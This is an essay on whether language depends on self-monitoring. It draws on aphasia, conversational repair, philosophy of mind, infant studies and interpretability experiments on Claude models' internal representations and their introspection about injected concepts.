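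The reverse also happens. One woman had lost almost all ability to understand speech, although her ears were undamaged. She still corrected, or tried to correct, many of her errors in speech sounds, but ignored her errors in meaning. These cases are hard to reconcile with Levelt's idea that people monitor themselves with the same system they use to understand others. The evidence is mixed, however. A study of 15 patients found no link between how often they tried to correct their errors and how well they understood speech, but when Roelofs reanalysed the data, skill at producing speech sounds did correlate with skill at perceiving them.

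These patients can still talk and understand after losing much of their ability to catch their own errors. This is good evidence that a person who already has a language can keep using it without monitoring each word. It is weaker evidence that language doesn't require monitoring at all, because the patients learned to talk before their injuries, when they could presumably notice their slips. A stronger counterexample to the language thesis would be someone who learned to speak without ever being able to notice their slips.

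The patients may also monitor themselves in other ways. Someone who doesn't hear that a word came out wrong may still know that they have forgotten an appointment, or feel unsure of the way home. And their speech can be very hard to follow, perhaps partly because nothing corrects it. Carl Wernicke suggested in 1874, in a passage that Levelt quotes, that some of a patient's faulty speech came from the loss of a correction that normally happens unconsciously. So aphasia is better evidence that monitoring improves speech than that speech is impossible without it.

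### Asking what someone meant

*Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* argues that conversation requires a kind of monitoring that solitary speech does not, because a speaker who catches every slip can still be misunderstood. Listeners have to keep track of whether they understand, ask for help when they don't, and show the speaker when they do. Smooth conversation therefore depends on people communicating about the conversation itself, which requires metacognition.

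People certainly ask for help often. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversations in 12 languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of recordings they found 2,053 cases in which someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. All 12 languages had the same three main ways of doing it:

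- an open request, such as "Huh?", which doesn't say what the problem is
- a restricted request, such as "Who?", which asks about one part
- a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", which asks the speaker to confirm a guess.

People tended to use the most specific kind of request they could. They chose an open request in an estimated 39% of cases under ordinary conditions, but in 78% when noise had interfered with the original remark. A specific request takes more effort from the listener but saves the speaker from repeating everything. On average, the request and answer together took about as long as the remark they repaired.

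Dingemanse and colleagues think a complex communication system would have little adaptive value if its users could not detect and correct problems. Suppose, for example, that someone gives directions with ten steps, and the listener has a 5% chance of misunderstanding each one. The listener will get the whole route right only 60% of the time. If the listener notices and clears up four out of five misunderstandings, the chance of an error at each step falls to 1%, and the chance of getting the whole route right rises to 90%.

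But directions that work 60% of the time are still directions in a language. Speakers could also raise the figure without any repair by repeating themselves or adding landmarks, much as many animals make their signals more reliable through repetition and redundancy. Readers of a book can't ask its author what a sentence means. Even where people can ask, they don't always get an answer. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) describes repairs on that website as "widely initiated but often uncompleted". Repair occurs in all 12 languages, which shows that it is extremely useful, and perhaps that language would not have evolved without it, but not that a language without repair is impossible.

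It is also unclear how much self-monitoring repair requires. Dingemanse and colleagues credit repair partly to a full theory of mind, which lets people notice differences between what they and others know. Some repairs seem to need much less. A listener might say "Huh?" because no interpretation came to mind, much as a monkey might decline a memory test because no picture came to mind. "Who?" could express curiosity about the world, in this case about which person had the baby, and Carruthers and Williams think a chimpanzee's search for food expresses the same kind of curiosity. "You mean John?" seems more demanding, because the listener treats an interpretation as a guess about what the speaker meant.

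Procedural metacognition may be enough to detect one's own signalling errors, as *Informational communication and metacognition* holds. If it is also enough for conversation, language could require self-monitoring, but that requirement might not explain why apes and macaques lack language, because they may already monitor themselves well enough. The requirement would rule out language only in animals that lack even feelings of uncertainty.

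### Telling others how sure one is

Speakers can also tell each other how confident they are, which can help them make better decisions together. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people saw two brief displays of striped patches and had to decide which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each chose alone, and if they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. In the first experiment, the 15 pairs were, on average, more sensitive to the contrast difference together than their better members were alone.

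Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which people share only their confidence. Suppose each person reports how strong the evidence is relative to their own usual error, and the pair goes by the sum of the two reports. If their sensitivities are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the useful parts of the reports add up to *s*₁ + *s*₂. The random errors partly cancel, so their combined spread is √2 times that of one report. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

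*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other only 0.3, the pair reaches 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone, because the weaker member's report contains as much random error as the stronger member's but much less information. According to the formula, talking helps only if the weaker member is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive as the stronger.

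The researchers tested this by secretly adding noise to what one member saw. The advantage of working together disappeared on average, and most pairs below the 41% limit did worse than their better member. In another experiment, members could tell each other only which display they had chosen, and pairs did no better than their better member, even though they learned the correct answer after every trial. When members could talk freely but never learned the correct answers, pairs again outperformed their better member.

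Self-monitoring clearly made communication more useful here, but communication was possible without it. The people who could exchange only their choices still communicated, and each pair did about as well as its better member. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (2021) found that pairs can also share confidence without words, implicitly through touch.

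### Finding the faulty step in a plan

In *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls connects language with thoughts about thoughts in another way, through planning. He considers a plan for a single occasion. Suppose I plan to lend Ann my car so that she can collect Ben, who will then unlock the office. If the office stays locked, I need to work out which step went wrong. Computer scientists call this a credit assignment problem.

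Trial and error is a slow way to correct a plan with several steps. A plan with five steps and four options for each has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible versions, so someone who varied the steps at random might need hundreds of attempts. Someone who realises that only the third step failed has three alternatives to try. Rolls proposes that people find the faulty step by thinking about the plan, which is itself a series of thoughts, and that this ability evolved because it makes correction much faster.

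Some corrections do not require a thought about a thought. If I find out that Ann never collected Ben, I can change the plan without considering my own beliefs, because what I have learned is about Ann. Rolls's proposal is more convincing when there is nothing to observe. I may then have to ask which of my assumptions was weakest, and recognise that I had only guessed that Ben had a key. This is close to declarative metacognition, the most demanding grade, because I am judging one of my own beliefs.

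Even so, the argument does not support the language thesis. Rolls uses it instead to try to explain felt experience, and writes that a system with only first-order thoughts "might be perfectly competent at language". Such a system could not think about its own thoughts or anyone else's, but it could understand a sentence like "If Ann collects Ben, he can unlock the office" and act on it, provided its symbols were connected to the right things in the world.

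In Rolls's theory, self-correction depends on language, rather than the reverse. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) explains that the system that corrects a plan needs syntax because the thoughts it works on are built up like sentences. Rolls counts this manipulation of symbols as language, whether or not anyone speaks it. An animal without language even in this broad sense could still learn from a failed plan by trial and error, but it could not think through the steps to find the one that failed.

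## The opposite view, that self-monitoring depends on language

Rolls is one of several theorists who think animals need language to examine their own thoughts. Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature without language has no beliefs, let alone beliefs about its own beliefs. José Luis Bermúdez accepts that animals think, but denies that they can think about their thoughts. Followers of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky hold that children learn to direct their own minds by talking, first to others and then to themselves. If any of these views is right, an animal's failure to monitor itself could result from its lack of language rather than cause it.

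### Belief and surprise

Davidson's argument has the widest scope.

1. A creature that has thoughts of any kind, such as hopes or intentions, must have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.
4. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

The first step is plausible, since someone who hopes that the cat is in the oak tree must believe various things about cats and trees. Davidson supports the second with an example. If I believe that there is a coin in my pocket and then find the pocket empty, I am surprised. Unlike being startled, being surprised involves noticing that I believed something false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims only that nobody could have enough beliefs to count as a believer without being open to such surprises, not that people are always thinking about their beliefs.

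The third step starts from the idea that beliefs can be false. To understand this, a creature must grasp that things are a certain way whatever anyone believes. Davidson thinks we get this idea from talking. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but often not its distance, because judging distance takes a second viewpoint. Similarly, two people who respond to the same object and talk about it can learn to distinguish the object from each person's view of it. Davidson admits that this is only an analogy. He does not claim to prove that there is no other way to get the idea of objective truth, writing, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

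Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argues that the second or third step fails however we understand "the concept of belief". If the concept is what the standard false-belief test measures, two-year-olds who say "I think the ball is under the bed" have beliefs but lack the concept until they are about four. If infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, as some experiments suggest, the concept doesn't require language. If the concept involves only a sense that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, Roskies thinks infants show it by being surprised. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal only one toy.

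Davidson could reply that these infants were merely startled. Their longer looking shows that something violated an expectation, but a finch's dopamine neurons also respond when the song it hears doesn't match the one it expects. This reply makes the second step of his argument harder to defend, though. If an infant can drop an expectation without noticing that it was false, I could presumably drop a belief in the same way. I would believe there was a coin in my pocket, find none, and then believe the pocket was empty, without ever thinking about my earlier belief. Davidson recognises that this would not be surprise, but he doesn't show why every believer must be capable of surprise.

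Even if Davidson is right, animals may still have procedural metacognition. Davidson accepts that a creature without beliefs can tell colours and sounds apart, learn, and apply what it has learned to new cases. Danón describes Michael Dummett's related view that animals have "proto-thoughts", which are part of what they are doing at the time and are correct or incorrect depending on whether the action succeeds. A monkey might need no more than this to decline a test it would fail.

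Davidson's argument is also compatible with the language thesis. He thinks people can understand each other's speech only if each has the concept of a shared world that they can be right or wrong about. So language and the concept of belief require each other, and a child acquires both together.

### Holding a thought in mind

Bermúdez (2003), in *Thinking Without Words*, makes the narrower claim that a thought can be the object of another thought only if a sentence of a public language expresses it. For example, to check the plan in which Ben unlocks the office, I have to consider the thought that Ben has a key and ask what reason I have to believe it. On Bermúdez's view, I need something that keeps the thought in mind and shows how its parts fit together. A mental picture of Ben with a key would not be enough, because it would fit equally well with the thought that he is returning someone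 else's key, whereas a sentence can distinguish the two thoughts. Bermúdez concludes that creatures without language can neither reflect on their own beliefs nor attribute beliefs to others.

According to *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts*, the argument appears to confuse thoughts with the things that represent them, or else to confuse what represents a thought with what we use to hold it in mind. The second distinction matters because even if a sentence helps us hold a thought in mind, much as writing down a sum helps with arithmetic, this doesn't show that nothing else could.

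*Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, another critical paper, calls the process psychologically unrealistic. It also argues that if inner speech has to reveal the structure of a thought, it is either superfluous or inaccurately described. Everyday inner speech suggests why. When I start to doubt my plan, I may say to myself only "Key?", which doesn't display the structure of any thought. If I still know which thought I am questioning, something other than the word must supply the rest of the thought.

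Bermúdez's claim is most plausible for elaborate self-criticism, such as finding the weak premise in an argument. Registering that a memory is weak seems to require less, because it takes only a signal about the memory, which doesn't have to specify what the memory is of. Bermúdez allows that many language-dependent abilities have "primitive analogues" in creatures without language.

### Talking to oneself

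In Vygotsky's account of child development, O'Connor (2020) explains in *The Natural Selection of Private and Inner Speech*, speech begins as a way of dealing with other people. Children then use it aloud to guide themselves, which psychologists call private speech, and eventually silently, as inner speech. For example, a parent might tell a child building a tower to put the big block at the bottom. Later the child says "big one first" while building alone, and later still only thinks it. A review that O'Connor quotes found recent research "largely supportive" of Vygotsky's claims about what private speech does, particularly its links with task difficulty and children's performance.

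Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) go much further in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, arguing that access itself requires external representations such as speech, mime and drawing. They accept that some animals monitor their own knowledge, as when monkeys decline memory tests, but think animals have no drive to share what such states are like. This implies that these animals monitor themselves but lack access, which is the reverse of the access-only thesis.

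The evidence supports a weaker claim, that language helps with self-monitoring. Fernando and colleagues cite studies in which children became worse at solving problems and monitoring errors when experimenters stopped them from talking to themselves or gesturing. This shows that children who have learned to use speech come to rely on it, though having to keep quiet may also have distracted them. Fernando and colleagues also point out that writing and sketching let adults keep track of more items than they could hold in memory, but this shows only that these tools extend access, not that they create it.

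One of their own examples counts against the stronger claim. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at 11 without any language. Joseph could not understand what a question was and seemed to live entirely in the present, yet he could draw and learn to play tic-tac-toe. To play, he had to combine what he saw on the board with what he remembered of the rules and choose a move, which is good evidence that he had access to information without language.

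### Learning from others what a feeling means

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, argue that people learn explicit metacognition from other people. They call metacognition explicit when it is conscious and held in working memory, where it can be used to control other mental processes. One sign of it is that it suffers when someone has to do a second demanding task. They leave open whether it requires language, so their hypothesis is about culture more broadly. It involves three skills:

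- *Discrimination* is telling confidence and doubt apart from other feelings. Fear of a bear, for instance, should not be mistaken for uncertainty about whether one has seen a bear. Peek-a-boo may help infants learn this, because adults use different words when the infant can and can't see a face.
- *Interpretation* is working out what a feeling indicates. People tend to take a statement that is easy to process as true. But when experimenters made the false statements easy to process and the true ones hard, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsity.
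- *Broadcasting* is expressing confidence in a way that others understand. If I say "sure" when I am 85% likely to be right, and you take it to mean 75%, you will give my opinion too little weight.

Teaching can improve self-monitoring. Schoolchildren learn more from texts and in mathematics after teachers show them how to question themselves and interpret difficulty. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task also made their confidence in a memory task more accurate.

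Comparisons between cultures are less helpful so far. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. This is a difference in bias, or how confident people are overall. Self-monitoring depends on sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who is 90% confident of every answer has no sensitivity. Heyes and colleagues know of no comparable research on whether sensitivity varies between cultures.

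This evidence shows that other people can improve metacognition, but not that metacognition depends on them, just as coaching improves running but children can run without it. Heyes and colleagues count the experiment with true and false statements as cultural learning because the experimenters arranged the statements to teach a lesson. But someone living alone could learn the same lesson in any setting where easy answers tended to be wrong.

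Macaques pose a further problem for Heyes and colleagues, who suggest that animals may pass metacognitive tests through automatic processes or simple associative learning. A second task impairs macaques' uncertainty responses, and Heyes and colleagues use this kind of impairment to identify explicit metacognition. Either macaques have explicit metacognition without having learned it from others, or the impairment is not a reliable sign of it.

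The hypothesis makes the testable prediction that children whose parents often ask "Are you sure?" during play will become better at judging their own confidence. It also predicts that people with high metacognitive sensitivity will be better at passing it on. To test whether people can pass on a general skill, Heyes and colleagues propose training some people on a perceptual task and then having them work with untrained partners on a memory task. If the partners' sensitivity improved, they would have learned a way of monitoring themselves rather than a habit that suits only one task.

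### Infants who ask for help

Infants provide a test of these theories because they have little or no speech. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) studied 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after 3 to 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box to get it. On "impossible" trials, a curtain kept the infant from seeing where the toy went. Half the infants had learned in training that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The others had not learned this, and their parents did not help.

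Infants who could ask for help pointed to the correct box 66% of the time, compared with 56% for infants who could not. They gave about as many correct answers but made fewer errors. Of the 40 who could ask, 14 never did, and those 14 were right only 56% of the time. Infants asked more often on impossible trials, and when they had seen where the toy went, they asked more often after longer delays. They had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, so they had little chance to learn which trials tended to go badly.

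The gain in accuracy is larger than expected if infants asked for help only when they had forgotten. An infant who guesses between two boxes is right half the time, so asking for help should prevent as many lucky guesses as errors. Suppose that infants remember where the toy is on 12 trials out of 100 and guess on the other 88, which gives the 56% accuracy of the group that couldn't ask for help. If they ask on 18 of the trials they have forgotten, roughly the rate in the experiment, they will get 47 of the remaining 82 right, or 57%. The infants who could ask may have sensed that some of their choices were wrong before making them, but chance or greater motivation might also have contributed. The link between asking and difficulty is better evidence of self-monitoring because it doesn't depend on comparing the two groups.

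An infant might also look at the parent whenever neither box seems right, without assessing its own memory. Goupil and colleagues point out that infants who weren't trained to ask for help sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on hard trials. So infants don't automatically turn to a parent when they have no answer. The infants trained to ask for help might still have learned to do it when their evidence was weak.

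Goupil and colleagues call this explicit metacognition, because the infants communicated their uncertainty. But someone can ask for help without telling anyone that they are uncertain, just as a dinner guest can ask for more wine without saying anything about their state of mind.

Even younger infants show signs of self-monitoring. Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, found that infants can estimate how likely a decision is to be right and detect their own errors. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, 12-month-olds turned to the better-informed adult only when they needed information. These infants could not yet talk, but they had spent a year with adults who talked and played games with them. The findings therefore count more against the idea that all self-monitoring depends on speaking than against the idea that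 it depends on culture.

All the theorists can accept these results by saying that infants have procedural but not declarative metacognition. Davidson could say that the infants have learned when to look at a parent without having any concept of error. Bermúdez could treat asking for help as a primitive analogue of reflection, because an infant can feel doubt without holding a thought in mind and examining it. For Vygotsky's followers, an infant who still relies on a parent for guidance is at the stage before self-guidance. Heyes and colleagues already accept that infants may inherit a basic capacity for implicit metacognition, on which explicit metacognition builds. However, these replies make it hard for a non-verbal test to prove the theories wrong. A better test is when children become able to judge what they know.

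### Three-year-olds who admit that they don't know

Children have seemed slow to make such judgements. In the standard test, an experimenter shows a child several toys, then puts one in a box out of the child's sight. When asked whether they know which toy is in the box, children as old as five often say that they do. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) suspected that the question seemed pointless to children because the experimenter already knew the answer.

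In their version, the child had a partner who had to identify a hidden toy animal to win a sticker, and who asked, "Do you know which animal it is?" Three-year-olds with only a blurry view of the animal admitted they didn't know on 81% of trials, but almost never said this when they could see it clearly. When the side facing them was opaque, they admitted ignorance on 63% of trials. When there was no partner and the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question, the figure was 45%, compared with 22% and 30% in two earlier studies.

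Meyer and colleagues designed the experiments to test the idea that explicit metacognition is mainly for communicating with others. The results only partly support it, because the advantage of having a partner was not statistically significant. Their box may have helped by making the contrast between seeing and not seeing more obvious, no matter who asked the question.

The study shows that children can make a simple declarative judgement that they don't know something about a year before most of them pass the standard false-belief test. This is still well after their first words. Theories that put language first predict this order, but we would also see it if the two abilities simply matured at different ages.

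### How both orders could be true

If language requires only procedural metacognition, declarative metacognition could still depend on language. Planer's proposal in *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* explains how conversation could have produced the declarative kind, and *Informational communication and metacognition* supplies an earlier stage. Together, they suggest the following history:

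1. Our ancestors, like living apes, understood something of other minds, and feelings of uncertainty helped them notice when a signal had gone wrong.
2. As they began to communicate about more things, they had more opportunities to misunderstand each other.
3. Those who could tell what they had failed to understand, and ask about it, gained more from conversation. This favoured changes that let them interpret their own minds with the abilities they used to interpret others'.
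4. Knowing their own minds better made more complex conversation possible, which made self-knowledge more useful still.

Planer thinks the new abilities probably spread through both genes and cultural learning, so the account can include much of what Heyes and colleagues propose. It also doesn't have to explain how either full language or full self-knowledge could have appeared without the other.

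On this account, an animal that lacks the concept of knowing could still learn a language, because it would acquire the concept while learning the language. If macaques turn out to have only procedural metacognition, this might be because they lack language.

### Evidence that could separate the two orders

Researchers could follow the same children over several years. If procedural metacognition helps children learn language, then among infants who know equally few words at 12 months, those who are better at asking for help when they need it should know more words at 20 months. If language produces declarative metacognition, then among 20-month-olds who are equally good at asking for help, those who know more words should be quicker to admit ignorance at age three. In Goupil and colleagues' experiment, infants who never asked for help tended to know fewer words, but the difference was not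 significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown which ability had helped the other, because the infants were measured at only one age.

Deaf children who have had little access to language could provide a clearer comparison. If only declarative metacognition depends on language, these children should decline hard tests as appropriately as other children do, but have trouble judging what they know, even when they can answer by pointing to pictures. Their judgments should improve as they learn to sign. But these children also miss much of what adults teach through conversation, so a delay alone would not distinguish Bermúdez's view from that of Heyes and colleagues.

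Another possible test is to study apes that have learned symbols from people. *Do animals have awareness of self?* reports some signs of self-awareness in animals exposed to human language, and more humanlike behaviour in those with more exposure. However, apes that live closely with people learn much else besides symbols. A fairer experiment would raise two groups in the same way but teach symbols to only one, then train both to press a key when they don't know an answer. If only the apes with symbols used the key correctly in new tasks, both when they had forgotten something and when they had never seen it, language would be the most likely explanation.

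## Language models as a test of what language requires

Experiments on children and apes can show whether language and self-monitoring develop together, but they are unlikely to produce a fluent speaker who lacks self-monitoring. A language model might be fluent without monitoring itself. It is a computer program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text, and it writes by making one prediction after another. Researchers can read its internal activity and remove or replace parts of it far more precisely than they could in a brain.

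Dehaene, Lau and Kouider defined access and self-monitoring by what a system does with information, so a machine could in principle have either. In a commentary, Dehaene and Naccache apply the same two criteria to Claude, a series of language models made by Anthropic. They wrote it while exchanging ideas with Anthropic's researchers in May and June 2026, and some of their questions led to new experiments.

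### Words that a model is ready to use

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for information that the model could put into words if the occasion arose. The model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in the state *h* at one layer would change the final state, from which the model picks its next word. They then averaged the results over a thousand samples of text:

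*J* = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(layer)

Multiplying a state by *J* estimates where such a state usually leads, and the researchers convert this estimate into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to write, now or later. In a single text, a pattern of activity might lead to "spider" only because of how that text happens to continue. Averaging over many texts identifies the patterns that tend to lead to "spider", which the model can use to say the word whenever it is relevant.

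Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns the J-space. About 25 are typically active at once. They account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity but have a large effect on its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, and "spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new pattern on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

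Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one piece of information could be used for many purposes, which most of the animal experiments did not test. They made the same swap, such as "China" for "France", in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. The success rate was modest, and especially low for numbers, but one pattern did often serve several purposes.

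### What survives when access is suppressed

The researchers next suppressed the J-space by removing its ten strongest patterns at every position in a text, across a range of layers. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's predictions of ordinary text changed much less, and it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, recognise acceptable sentences and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

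The model's text stayed fluent partly because the researchers did not remove the patterns for the ten words that the intact model ranked as most likely to come next, which helps to protect ordinary prediction. They kept these patterns because they wanted to disrupt the model's reasoning rather than stop it from saying particular words.

Another experiment avoids the problem. The researchers gave the model eight passages and replaced the pattern for each passage's language with the pattern for another language. When they replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one, the model said the Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must have had information about the language in a form that could guide its writing but not its answers, much as a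 patient with blindsight can locate an object without being able to report it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the suppressed model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Here "higher-order" means "complex", not "about other mental states". The model lost access to its intermediate conclusions, which would make it bad at translating and summarising whether or not it had ever monitored itself. The losses therefore suggest that using language well requires access, but they are little evidence about whether it requires self-monitoring.

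### Before and after assistant training

Evidence about self-monitoring comes from comparing the model before and after post-training, which teaches it to answer as an assistant. Before post-training, the base model has learned only to predict text. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space at both stages, but its contents differed.

In one experiment, each version was told to copy a sentence without thinking about something else, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden topic nearly always appeared in the J-space of both. The two versions differed in what appeared with it. The results below cover 40 topics.

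| Words in the J-space while copying | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
| "damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |

Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the topic. Dehaene and Naccache take this and similar results to mean that the base model has access but does not seem to have self-monitoring, and that post-training adds the first signs of it. Their reading fits the 2017 claim that one capacity can exist without the other.

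Gurnee and colleagues are more tentative. They call the words a possible trace of metacognition, and point out that the instruction itself, rather than the failure to follow it, may have prompted the words. The two explanations are hard to separate because the model almost never kept the topic out. If it had succeeded on half the trials, and "damn" had appeared only when it failed, the case for self-monitoring would be much stronger.

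The base model may also have more self-monitoring than Dehaene and Naccache's reading suggests. The failure words appeared in it on some trials. When the researchers made either version begin an answer with a factual error, words such as "false" and "although" appeared in the J-space. This may be only a first-order response to a false statement, but a system that registers that it has just written something false has at least the beginnings of error detection. Dehaene and Naccache suggest testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. No one has yet done this with a base model, so the evidence that it lacks self-monitoring is mostly that none has been found.

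### Models that sometimes notice a planted thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested self-monitoring more directly in earlier Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was about to discuss a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so that it could not rely on reading what it had written.

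The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, and injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Base models often reported injected thoughts when there were none, and none did better overall than it would have by always saying no. As with a pigeon that fails an opt-out test, this failure may not show a lack of self-monitoring, since base models have not learned to answer questions about themselves.

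Even when models succeed in these experiments, they may not need a thought about a thought. Lindsey's definition requires a model that says it is thinking about love to first represent that it has a thought about love, rather than merely have an impulse to write "love". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of such a representation.

Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles how people monitor their speech. When Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", into a model's answer, the model later called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have compared the word with its earlier state, much as speakers in Levelt's account compare their words with the message they meant to express. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed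 this most clearly.

### What fluent models suggest about language

Producing fluent sentences does not seem to require explicit self-monitoring, the kind whose results a system can report or use for other purposes. Base models write fluently with few signs of it, and so does Opus 4.1, although it missed about four out of five injected thoughts. This inference goes beyond these researchers' own claims, and none of them set out to test what language requires.

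Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues separates the two abilities within one model. They disabled the 1% of components that best carry J-space patterns from one word to later ones. The rate at which the model correctly named an injected thought fell from 54% to 9%, but its prediction of the next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled other components at random. The researchers had already written into the model's answer that it had detected a thought, which weakens this evidence. The model only had to name the thought, and that may need access rather than self-monitoring.

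A base model may have learned to write without ever being able to monitor itself explicitly, unlike people with aphasia, who learned to talk before they stopped noticing their errors. If Dehaene and Naccache are right about base models, and fluent writing counts as having language, a system can have both access and language without explicit self-monitoring. The two theses together rule this out, at least for this grade of self-monitoring.

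The inference does not extend to the lower grades. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. It might give "Paris" 95% after "The capital of France is", but spread the probability over hundreds of names after "My neighbour is called". This spread reflects uncertainty and affects what the model writes, but the model need not represent its own uncertainty. Weak evidence about drifting dots can affect whether an animal declines a trial in the same way.

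A model also processes each word it writes before choosing the next, so it can respond to its own mistakes. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model wrote that it detected nothing, used "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, called this odd and changed its answer. Lindsey excludes such cases because the model could have inferred the thought from its own text. But people also catch some of their errors by listening to themselves, so language models don't refute the thesis that language requires self-monitoring if this kind of monitoring is enough.

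### Doubts about the method

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel objects that the J-space is reportable by construction. If a theory equates consciousness with what a system can report, and researchers look for consciousness by working backwards from reports, no result could count against the theory. Hoel also argues that Gurnee and colleagues drew the line between the workspace and the final layers after seeing the data, a judgement that Gurnee and colleagues admit was "somewhat post-hoc". An early analysis of open models, which anyone can download, did not show the sharp division into three groups of layers that they reported in Sonnet 4.5.

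This is a serious objection to using the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but a weaker one to the inference about language. The method guarantees that the patterns influence the model's words, but it doesn't guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" will change what the model says about a passage while leaving its Spanish intact.

Butlin and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether the J-space is a single workspace. Its patterns might influence the rest of the model through many separate routes with little connecting them. The comparison with animals requires only that some information be accessible, and they think the evidence for that is strong.

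Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, repeated some of the experiments with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Their tests with several languages and with typing errors worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because of mistakes in the replication. The result for two-step questions was unclear because swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the questions may have been too easy to require two steps. Nanda is convinced that models have something like a working memory that the method partly reveals. But the team's list of replicated experiments does not include the comparison of a model before and after post-training, which matters most for self-monitoring.

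The method may also miss self-monitoring. It finds only patterns that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and no single word expresses a thought such as "I may have misremembered this." It also doesn't show how the words it finds relate to each other. If "wrong" and "answer" both appear, the model might be representing that someone else's answer is wrong, that its own is, or that it is likely to get the next one wrong. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether J-space patterns are higher-order states or just more accessible first-order ones.

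Nanda's team may have found an example of monitoring that an English vocabulary would not reveal. Qwen's vocabulary has single entries for many Chinese expressions, and those meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" became active when the model read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the team suppressed these patterns, the model missed the intended meaning more often. For example, in response to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognising the pun. The results are preliminary, and the patterns might represent a property of the sentence rather than the model's failure to understand it. But Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar patterns that the method cannot detect. If so, a base model could monitor its own understanding without any sign of it in the J-space.

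### Borrowed language and meaning

These models learned existing languages from text written by people who monitor themselves and who had often corrected their mistakes before anyone else read it. During training, an algorithm compared each of the model's predictions with the word that came next and adjusted the model to reduce the error. Donald could therefore say that the comparison of attempts with a standard, which skilled practice requires, took place outside the model. The models' fluency doesn't show whether our ancestors needed self-monitoring to create a language, or whether a community without it could maintain one.

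Artificial agents that start without any human text could provide a better test of this. Researchers could have groups of agents develop their own signals to solve problems together, give the agents in only some groups a way to estimate their own reliability, and compare the signals each group develops.

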